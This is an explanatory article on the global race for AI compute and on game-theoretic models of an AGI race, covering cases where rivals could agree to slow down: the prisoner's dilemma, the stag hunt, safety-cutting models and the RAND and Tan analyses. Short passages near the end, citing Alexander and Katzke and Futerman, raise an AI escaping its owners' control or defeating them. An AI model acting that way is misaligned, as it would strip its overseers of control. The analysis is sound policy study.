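# Slowing the race for AI computing power: when rivals could agree to delay AGI

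## What are rivals racing to control, and what is a Nash equilibrium?

Companies and states, especially in the United States and China, are racing to control the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run the most capable artificial intelligence. People in the field call these resources compute. Most of the rivals want compute because they hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, or because they fear someone else will build it first. Many also say they would prefer a slower pace. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain how rivals can prefer to slow down and still race.

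### What compute consists of

An AI chip starts as a design, usually from Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD. Lithography machines then use light to print the circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that can print the finest patterns. The research institute Epoch AI traces the later steps in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the logic wafers that do the calculating. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which stores data and feeds it quickly to the processor. TSMC then packages logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot provide enough connections between them. The finished chips go into servers in data centres, which need cooling, networks and as much electricity as a small city.

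With so few suppliers, a shortage at one step holds up everything after it. In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging was in short supply, and Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD together took nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. TSMC expanded, and memory ran short instead. By the second half of 2025, the same four companies were using nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the ASML machines. Logic wafers have been easier to get because AI chips used only about 11% of leading-edge capacity in 2024 and 2025, and their designers could outbid phone and PC makers. Buyers can therefore get a bigger share of existing output fairly quickly by paying more, but new output takes longer.

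Compute can also be counted, unlike most other ingredients of AI. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to this unit by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

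The count is a rough estimate. Chip companies do not consistently disclose sales, and most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Theoretical peak speed also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a model is running. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for running AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in one year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

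Chips are still much easier to count than ideas or talent, and each chip can be in only one company's data centre at a time. For these reasons, proposals for checking an agreement between rivals often start with counting chips. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, observed that people with quite different aims had also converged on compute as their point of leverage. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wanted chip sales restricted to firms that could show safe and ethical use, while others wanted export controls to reduce the risk of human extinction.

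### Who holds it

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimated that the world's AI compute had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia accounted for over 60% of it. More recent sales figures suggest slower but still very fast growth. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

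Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, according to the customs-based estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

The largest AI data centers now draw about as much power as a big city. San Diego, for comparison, averages about 800 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists, as of November, the New Carlisle site of Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic at about 1,037 megawatts, SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. About 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the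 true value, so the order of the top two could easily be reversed.

Power is a poor stand-in for computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, only 7% of its computing capacity. Huawei's chips evidently do less work per watt, so a country with plenty of electricity can still be short of compute. The gap is not about to close. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

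The Chinese figures are less reliable than the American ones. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle figure of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. That estimate covers only chips that physically entered the country, but Chinese customers can also rent computing time abroad, which Epoch AI says American rules generally permit.

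Renting makes it harder to tell who controls computing power inside the United States too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey, cautions that a supercomputer's location does not establish who uses it, since many are available through the cloud. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, even though the two companies develop competing models.

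The four largest cloud companies spent $413 billion on capital investment in 2025, 84% more than the year before, and Quartz (2026) reported a projection of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. Epoch AI describes worldwide AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year. It estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share.

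### The "substrate monopoly" claim

Some writers think this competition will displace all others. Emerj's *Substrate Monopoly* states this view most boldly. The article comes from a publisher of business research on AI, and the events it mentions suggest it dates from about mid-2023. It proposes that for the rest of the 21st century, all economic, political and military competition between the most powerful nations and organisations will be about control of "the computational substrate that houses human experience and artificial intelligence", meaning the servers and computers themselves. It argues that people will move more and more of their work, records and relationships into digital worlds, that those worlds cannot exist without hardware, and that whoever controls the hardware will then control human destiny. It also describes an AGI more powerful than the term usually implies, with abilities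 that "far outstrip" what humans can contemplate.

The article fairly calls this a supposition and supports it by analogy. Mammals spread into the niches dinosaurs left empty, and steam engines shifted power from monarchs to industrialists. These cases make it plausible that a new technology changes who holds power, but they do not show that all rivalry will narrow to a single resource. States that quarrel over land, water or energy today have shown no sign of stopping.

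The article's survey of the contenders also fits poorly with its thesis, because it implies that owning the machines is not enough to control the substrate. It compares the builders of AI hardware to shovel-sellers in a gold rush, who make a safe living but seldom the biggest fortune. It gives the best chances to companies such as Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon because they control how people reach AI, though governments might still take over a developer that threatened them.

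Emerj lists contenders with their advantages and weaknesses, but it offers no model of the choices open to each or of what each would gain or lose from every combination of choices. Without such a model, nobody can work out whether a struggle for control is unavoidable or whether the contenders would do better to hold back.

### The race for chips and the race to AGI

A more modest claim is that compute determines who reaches AGI. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, says that "in the end, it all comes down to compute", and points out that TSMC depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. Compute matters, but AGI would also require algorithms, data and skilled people, and a country can lead in one of these and trail in another.

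RAND, an American research organisation, predicted in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) that Chinese models would match American ones within the year, while the United States would keep far more chips and better ones. It explained that both could happen because a single strong model needs much less compute than an economy that runs AI everywhere. Good data and training methods can also make up for some missing hardware. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than xAI's Grok 4, achieved comparable results on several benchmarks through careful selection and cleaning of its training data. This shows that some substitution is possible, but not how much, because those benchmarks measure only part of a model's ability. A JPMorganChase report credits China with a large pool of engineers, low-cost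 models, abundant energy and control over some critical points in the hardware supply chain.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from mid-2025, goes further and rejects the idea that compute is a choke point. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released advanced models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite American export controls on chips. It also cites Huawei's effort to rebuild the chip supply chain inside China as a sign of how hard it is to stop Chinese firms from keeping pace. The later figures on Huawei weaken that second example, but they do not refute the first, because they measure hardware and DeepSeek's success was in models.

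The two races could draw closer together. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic probably do not use most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so they have been able to increase their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Within a few years they may be unable to keep increasing their share, and their growth would then depend on how fast the world makes chips. One developer's extra chips would come more directly at another's expense. The difference between the races matters to anyone who wants a slower pace, because a halt to chip purchases would leave researchers free to find better algorithms for the chips already in place.

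### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory supplies the parts that the substrate argument lacks. For example, imagine that two bakeries are on the same street, and each week their owners decide separately whether to open on Sunday. The owners are the *players*. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, counting everything that matters to them, such as takings, tiredness and lost regular customers. The numbers below are invented and are the same for both owners.

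| This baker | The other baker | This baker's payoff | Payoff if a free Sunday is worth 3 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| closes | closes | 6 | 9 |
| opens | closes | 8 | 8 |
| closes | opens | 0 | 3 |
| opens | opens | 4 | 4 |

A *best reply* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player chooses. In the first column of payoffs, if the other baker closes, opening earns 8 and closing earns 6. If the other baker opens, opening earns 4 and closing earns nothing. Opening is the best reply whatever the other baker does, which makes it a *dominant strategy*.

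A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. When both bakers open, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because a baker who closed alone would drop from 4 to 0. Both closing is not an equilibrium, because either baker could open and rise from 6 to 8. Yet both would be better off if they both closed, with 6 each instead of 4, so an equilibrium can be an outcome that everyone involved dislikes.

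Suppose that both bakers come to value a free Sunday more, as in the last column. Closing is now the best reply to closing (9 against 8), and opening is still the best reply to opening (4 against 3). Neither choice is dominant any longer, and the game has two equilibria, one with both shops closed and one with both open. (There is a third, in which each baker tosses a coin.) Which one comes about depends on what each baker expects of the other, as well as on the payoffs. Two bakers who would both prefer to close may keep opening for years because they don't trust each other.

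None of this would help if the game were zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. The players would have nothing to agree on, because no outcome could be better for both. The bakers' game is not zero-sum, because with the first payoffs they have 12 points between them when both close and 8 otherwise. The Cairo Review makes a similar objection to American policy. It argues that many in Washington treat AI as a contest won by whoever reaches AGI first, and so overlook losses that both countries could suffer, such as a war over Taiwan or the failure of joint work on safety. Whether the objection holds depends on how large those losses are compared with the prize for winning, and the essay does not try to measure either.

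The bakers face this choice every week. In a *repeated game* like this, the same players face the same choice many times, and each can respond to what the other did before. With the first payoffs, if both have been closing on Sundays, a baker who opens gains 2 points that Sunday. If the other responds by opening every Sunday afterwards, the first baker then gets 4 points a week instead of 6. Closing can therefore become an equilibrium, even though opening is dominant on any single Sunday, if both expect to stay in business long enough for the later losses to outweigh the early gain and each can see whether the other is open.

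## Why would each rival race if all prefer a slower pace?

The bakers can punish each other because they face the same choice every Sunday. A race to AGI may not allow this, since it could end when one rival succeeds or something goes badly wrong. It helps to start with rivals who choose only once.

The heads of two companies still in the race have said they would prefer a slower pace. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

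### One race in numbers

Suppose two rivals each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI slowly or race. All the numbers here are invented. Whoever builds a safe AGI first gets 100 and the other gets nothing. If there is a disaster, each loses 100 and nobody gets the prize. Rivals who choose the same speed are equally likely to win, but if only one races, it wins 90% of the time.

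| This rival | The other rival | Chance of disaster | This rival's chance of winning if there is no disaster | This rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goes slowly | goes slowly | 5% | 50% | 42.5 |
| races | goes slowly | 20% | 90% | 52 |
| goes slowly | races | 20% | 10% | −12 |
| races | races | 30% | 50% | 5 |

A lone racer has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster and wins in 90% of those cases, so it has a 72% chance of gaining 100. It also has a 20% chance of losing 100, so its expected payoff is 72 − 20 = 52.

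If one rival goes slowly, the other earns 52 by racing and 42.5 by going slowly. If one rival races, the other earns 5 by racing and loses 12 by going slowly. Racing is a dominant strategy, so both race and earn 5 each, though they would earn 42.5 each if both went slowly. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

Each rival races because a racer gets most of the benefit of racing and only part of the harm. A lone racer raises its chance of winning the prize from 47.5% to 72%, which adds 24.5 to its payoff. It also raises the risk of disaster by 15 percentage points, which subtracts 15. Its rival's payoff falls by 54.5, but the racer has no reason to count that loss. Slowing down is even less attractive when the other side is racing. It would cut the risk of disaster from 30% to 20%, a gain of 10, but it would also cut the slower side's chance of winning from 35% to 8%, a loss of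 27.

Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not the exact figures, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out when it sets out a similar table to dispute it. The ranking can change, for instance if a disaster is much worse than losing the race. Governments might accept even the high risks in the table. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

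### Cutting safety to get ahead

Real developers have more than two speeds to choose from. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up, and many later models build on it.

Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

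Dropping all precautions adds exactly 1 to a team's score, so how tempting this is depends on μ. When μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and a team gains little by being reckless. When μ is close to zero, skill hardly matters, and no team takes any precautions in the only Nash equilibrium.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A team that lowers its safety level, *s*, by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But disaster becomes slightly more likely in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *se*/μ equals 1/*n*, so the equilibrium safety level is μ/(*en*), or complete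 safety if that exceeds 1. Having more teams (*n*) or more enmity (*e*) lowers this level.

Teams behave differently when they know more. If each knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety further than strong ones to make up the difference. If everyone knows everything, the most capable team always wins, but it has to be reckless enough that overtaking it isn't worth the extra risk to the second team. That happens when the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*. A leader that is far ahead can therefore be careful, and a leader with a rival close behind cannot. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

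| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lowering enmity never increases the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing so by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities, including their own, because a team with that knowledge can judge when cutting corners would benefit it. However, knowing everything isn't always worse than knowing a little. With two teams, and enmity and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 67% when every team knows all capabilities and 78% when each knows only its own. These results are about knowledge of capabilities, so they don't settle whether rivals should check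 each other's conduct.

Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found a more general version of this exception. In his model, players compete through an activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. If that is right, a campaign to reduce the number of AI developers would achieve little unless it removed the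 most reckless one or left only one.

In Armstrong's model, each team also chooses its safety level only once. Fudenberg and Koh note that the model therefore leaves out questions about what rivals can observe and how they coordinate over time. The model explains how teams get into a dangerous race, but not what would happen if one of them visibly slowed down.

### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, use different assumptions and reach the opposite conclusion about the number of companies. In their model, companies must divide limited resources between speed, which improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end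 in catastrophe.

In the model, each company can expect to gain from achieving AGI until the number of companies passes a critical market size. Beyond that, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the companies still race for it. Wioletta Dziuda, who teaches at the public policy school UChicago Harris, explained in the school's account of the research (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

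Suppose the chance of disaster in the invented table is 40% instead of 30% when both rivals race. Each then gets −10, and both would be better off if nobody built AGI at all. But a rival that slowed down alone would get −12, so both still race.

This helps explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions of dollars on it. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may support regulation out of self-interest, because rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. In the model, if one company could convincingly commit to a slower pace, its competitors would slow down too and all of them could end up better off, but it is hard to make such a commitment convincing.

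The critical size also affects whether limits on compute make AGI safer. In this model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. But when there are few companies, it can also make AGI safer, because they can put more resources into safety as well as speed. Above the critical size, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. A cap on compute could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a handful of developers. Whether today's industry is above or below the critical size depends on how large the prize and the risk are, and people who have thought hard about both disagree widely.

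### When is racing dominant?

RAND researchers reduced the choice between two countries to a single inequality. They did so at the organisation where Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. (The mathematician Albert Tucker named it later. In the usual story, the players are two suspects who must each decide whether to betray the other.)

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. That country gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates and puts less effort into reducing risks. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance *x*, less than half, of developing AGI. If at least one accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for harms such as loss of control over AI, new weapons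 of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

When the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs *c*. Racing is therefore dominant when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If first place is worth 100, second place is worth nothing and *x* is 0.1, the left side is 40. Any shared cost below 40 leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 40, both going slowly is also an equilibrium, as it was for the bakers who highly valued a free Sunday.

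In the RAND model, the cost *c* does not affect a country's choice once its rival has accelerated, because both will bear that cost whatever the country does. This is a strong assumption. In the invented table, a country that holds back while its rival races still lowers the risk of disaster by ten percentage points. The RAND model also assumes that both countries see the benefits and risks the same way, although disagreement about the risks is one of the main obstacles to slowing down. If one country put the shared cost at 50 and the other at 10, the second would race, and the first would then do best to race too.

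Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds. In each round there is a chance *p* that AGI doesn't arrive, and the countries meanwhile earn smaller returns from ordinary progress in AI. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, both going slowly is an equilibrium when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*,

where *C* is the return in each round when both go slowly and *F* is the return to a country that accelerates alone. Take the numbers above and a shared cost of 30. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, going slowly must earn about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, going slowly must earn 10 more. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

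A country that moves faster would usually have better products to sell, so it isn't obvious why slow development would earn more before AGI arrives. The condition is easier to meet if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, as the bakers did. Then, if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, it is enough that both countries earn more when both go slowly than when both accelerate.

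### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

In the RAND model, a severe enough risk makes mutual restraint possible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that such a risk does not make restraint possible once the race has begun.

Suppose that either of two rivals could deploy an AGI. Its value is *V*, the cost of deploying it is *I*, the probability that it is safe is π, and the damage to each rival if it is unsafe is *D*. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the two can expect:

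- the leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- the follower: −(1 − π)*D*

A rival faces the same expected damage, (1 − π)*D*, whether it leads or follows, so the damage doesn't affect its choice. Leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/π, however bad the disaster would be.

A rival with no competitor would deploy the AGI only if it were worth the risk, which requires *V* to be above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between the value at which rivals deploy in a race and this higher value the *suicide region*, because a rational rival deploys there even though it expects to lose by it. Suppose that the AGI has a 70% chance of being safe, deployment costs 10 and a disaster would do 100 in damage to each rival. A rival will deploy once the AGI is worth about 14, but the AGI would have to be worth 57 to justify the risk to that rival alone, and 100 to justify the risk to both. Greater potential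 damage widens the suicide region without deterring anyone. If the damage rises to 1,000, rivals still deploy at 14, but the AGI would have to be worth 443 to justify the risk to the rival deploying it.

Nuclear deterrence differs from an AGI race because a country that refrains from striking first normally survives, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes. Refraining from deploying AGI does not protect a country if its rival deploys an unsafe one.

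A developer that wants to prevent a disaster may race harder because it believes its own AGI is safer than its rival's. Suppose it gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Leading then seems to reduce the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. If a disaster would be a loss of 100, this reduction is worth 10 to the developer. That covers the whole cost of deployment in the example above, so the developer would deploy an AGI of any positive value. Tan calls this extra motive the *saviour premium* and sees it in the public statements of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The premium grows with the size of the disaster, so the developers most worried about catastrophe may have the strongest reason to race. If two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

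The cancellation assumes that if one rival waits, the other deploys straight away and the danger is just as great. This is a demanding assumption, which Tan acknowledges openly and contrasts with the RAND model, where countries choose before the race begins. If restraint lowered the chance of disaster even slightly, the size of the disaster would affect the decision. For example, with damage of 1,000, if holding back lowered the chance from 30% to 28%, perhaps because the rival sometimes waited too, that reduction would be worth 20, and the value at which a rival deploys would triple, from 14 to 43.

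There is less evidence on whether developers give up safety for speed. Tan cites OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling highly capable AI, after both its leaders resigned. The decision fits the model, but companies reorganise for many reasons.

### Is second place worth so little?

In each of these models, rivals race only if first place is worth much more than second. In the invented table, the loser gets nothing. In the RAND model, the gap is *A* − *B*. In Armstrong's model, enmity creates the gap. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends that model, notes that a company may prefer a rival's success to a disaster if coming first isn't a great advantage. Tan assumes that the follower's share is close to zero because the first AGI would give its owner military, economic and political dominance.

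Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argued in 2024 that a country a few months behind on AGI could stay behind for good. The leader could use its AGI to start an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, and gain a decisive advantage. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes the passage.

The blogger Scott Alexander disputes this way of thinking in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before GPT-5 existed. He notes that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power between countries didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity. The pioneers of cars and computers also prospered, others caught up, and the centre of chip manufacturing is now in Taiwan.

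Nuclear weapons are Alexander's main exception, because a country either has them or doesn't. When the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly worse planes, but they had nothing comparable when it invented nuclear weapons. Alexander thinks AI is usually more like the bomber, so a developer two years behind has a somewhat worse AI and can still catch up.

AI would be more like nuclear weapons if a system could improve itself so quickly that the leader jumped far ahead overnight. Alexander is sceptical that this will happen, partly because a shortage of compute often holds AI back. He adds that nobody could control such a system, because there would be no time to correct one version before the next arrived. He therefore thinks many people who want to win the race are being inconsistent. A short delay does little harm if AI is an ordinary technology, and if it is extraordinary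 enough for a short lead to be decisive, they should worry far more about safety than about winning.

This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the danger and still insists on winning. It is less convincing against Aschenbrenner, whose claim requires only a lead of several months that keeps growing, not an overnight jump. A developer might have time in those months to test its systems. Having more compute could also help the developer keep its lead, since a rival that stole its methods would still need the chips. Chinese developers have stayed fairly close in model quality with far fewer chips, which supports Alexander, but that evidence comes from today's AI, while the disagreement is about AGI.

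Alexander also focuses mostly on the balance of power between countries. The chance to get rich, as Edison, Karl Benz and Henry Ford did, could be enough to make companies race even if their countries gained nothing lasting from it.

History gives some idea of how badly losing countries fare. Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft bachelor's thesis, points out that by 1980 Japan's income per person was about 77% of America's, although Japan had lost the Second World War. He takes this as a rough sign that the winner of an AI race might leave the loser with a lot. But this is only one case, and Japan's outcome reflects how the United States chose to treat it as much as how defeated countries usually fare.

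A fairly modest prize for second place could change the game. Suppose that, in the invented table, the loser of a race that ends without a disaster gets a second prize, while the winner still gets 100. If the second prize is worth more than about 24, going slowly becomes the best reply to a rival that goes slowly. If it is worth more than about 46, going slowly is the best reply whatever the rival does, so the dilemma disappears. The second prize has to be larger in Tan's model, because the follower's share comes out of the winner's. With the numbers used earlier and damage of 100, the follower would need 43% of the AGI's value before rivals would wait until deployment was worth the risk to both.

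The rivals' beliefs about the value of second place matter as much as its real value. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the benefits of racing may be overestimated, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Suppose second place is actually worth 30. Two governments that knew this could both go slowly, and neither would gain by racing. But if one thinks second place is worth nothing, it will race whatever the other does. The better-informed government then gets about 10 by going slowly and about 16 by racing, so it races too.

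## When can a slower pace hold without an outside enforcer?

A bigger prize for second place can remove the dilemma, and so can a bigger loss from disaster. The earlier table of invented numbers set each rival's loss from a disaster at 100, equal to the prize for winning. Someone who thinks a disaster could end civilisation would set that loss much higher. The next table changes only the loss and keeps the chances of winning and of disaster the same.

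| This rival | The other rival | Payoff if a disaster costs 100 | Payoff if it costs 200 | Payoff if it costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goes slowly | goes slowly | 42.5 | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| races | goes slowly | 52 | 32 | 12 |
| goes slowly | races | −12 | −32 | −52 |
| races | races | 5 | −25 | −55 |

At a loss of 200, going slowly is the best reply to a rival that goes slowly (37.5 against 32), but racing is still the best reply to a rival that races (−25 against −32). Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller meal that doesn't depend on anyone else. The bakers who valued a free Sunday highly were in the same position. At a loss of 300, going slowly is the best choice whatever the rival does.

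Against a slow rival, racing adds 24.5 to the expected prize and 15 percentage points to the risk, so it is the better choice only if the loss is below 24.5/0.15, or about 163. Against a rival that races, it adds 27 to the expected prize and 10 percentage points to the risk, so it is the better choice until the loss reaches 270. Between these two losses, a side does better by matching its rival's pace.

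In a prisoner's dilemma, each rival would race even if it were sure the other would go slowly, so somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by punishing whoever races. In a stag hunt, a slower pace can hold without an enforcer if the rivals trust each other enough, and how much trust they need depends on the loss. At a loss of 200, going slowly is the better choice for a rival that sees at least a 56% chance of the other doing the same. The required chance is 91% at a loss of 170 and 13% at a loss of 250.

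Promises do little to create that trust. With a loss of 200, a rival that secretly intends to race gets 32 if the other side goes slowly and −25 if the other side races too. A rival therefore has a good reason to promise restraint whether or not it intends to keep the promise.

### Do real rivals have these payoffs?

*Against racing to AGI* argues that people who favour racing have misjudged the payoffs. It starts from their view of the race and changes one payoff at a time. The numbers below only rank the outcomes.

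| Outcome for one rival | As supporters of racing see it | With more risk when both race | With less to gain from racing alone | With the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The paper gives several reasons for thinking that a race is riskier than its supporters admit. Making AGI do what its developers intend would remove only one kind of danger. People could still misuse it, a frightened rival could start a war to stop it, and competition could push societies into gradually handing over control. Laws and institutions take time to adapt, and faster AI doesn't speed them up much. Safety testing is also of little use if a developer would lose too much by stopping when a test goes badly.

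Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need more advanced AI to study, so slowing AI development would slow their work too. *Against racing to AGI* answers that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it.

These extra risks don't change anyone's best reply in the paper's tables. In the second column of numbers, racing still scores higher whether the rival slows down (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). But the paper lowers the payoff only when both rivals race, and a lone racer runs extra risks too. In the invented table, raising the loss from a disaster hurts a lone racer four times as much as it hurts two slow rivals, which turns the dilemma into a stag hunt. The paper's argument about risk is therefore stronger than its tables suggest.

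The next change comes from doubts that the winner could dominate everyone else. To do so, a country might need AI many generations ahead of its rival's, but it is more likely to be only slightly ahead. This makes racing alone worth the same as holding back together. Only the last change makes restraint strictly better, but it is the least helpful one here because part of the extra value comes from agreements with monitoring and penalties, which are forms of enforcement.

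Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, instead accept the assumptions of their opponents, Americans who want a national project, like the one that built the atomic bomb, to build artificial superintelligence. This is an AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than AGI. Katzke and Futerman say the project only makes sense if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and if states understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that, under these assumptions, racing threatens the survival of the state that races.

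One danger of racing is war. Superintelligence would be decisive only if it could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, so a nuclear-armed rival might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The racing state couldn't rely on its rivals' ignorance to prevent an attack, because the argument for racing assumes that they understand what is at stake, and a project this large would be hard to hide. Rivals might hold off if they expected to win the race themselves, but then the state could lose.

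Another danger is losing control of the AI, since one that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner. Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would be decisive only if the AI's abilities grew extremely quickly, because otherwise rivals could keep up, and that control is hardest to keep during rapid growth. Even if the state kept control, whoever ran the AI would have enormous power at home, which could end democracy in the United States.

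A state faces these dangers even if it races alone. If they make racing alone worse for it than holding back together, the race is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would race only if they expected others to. They call this a *trust dilemma*, another name for a stag hunt.

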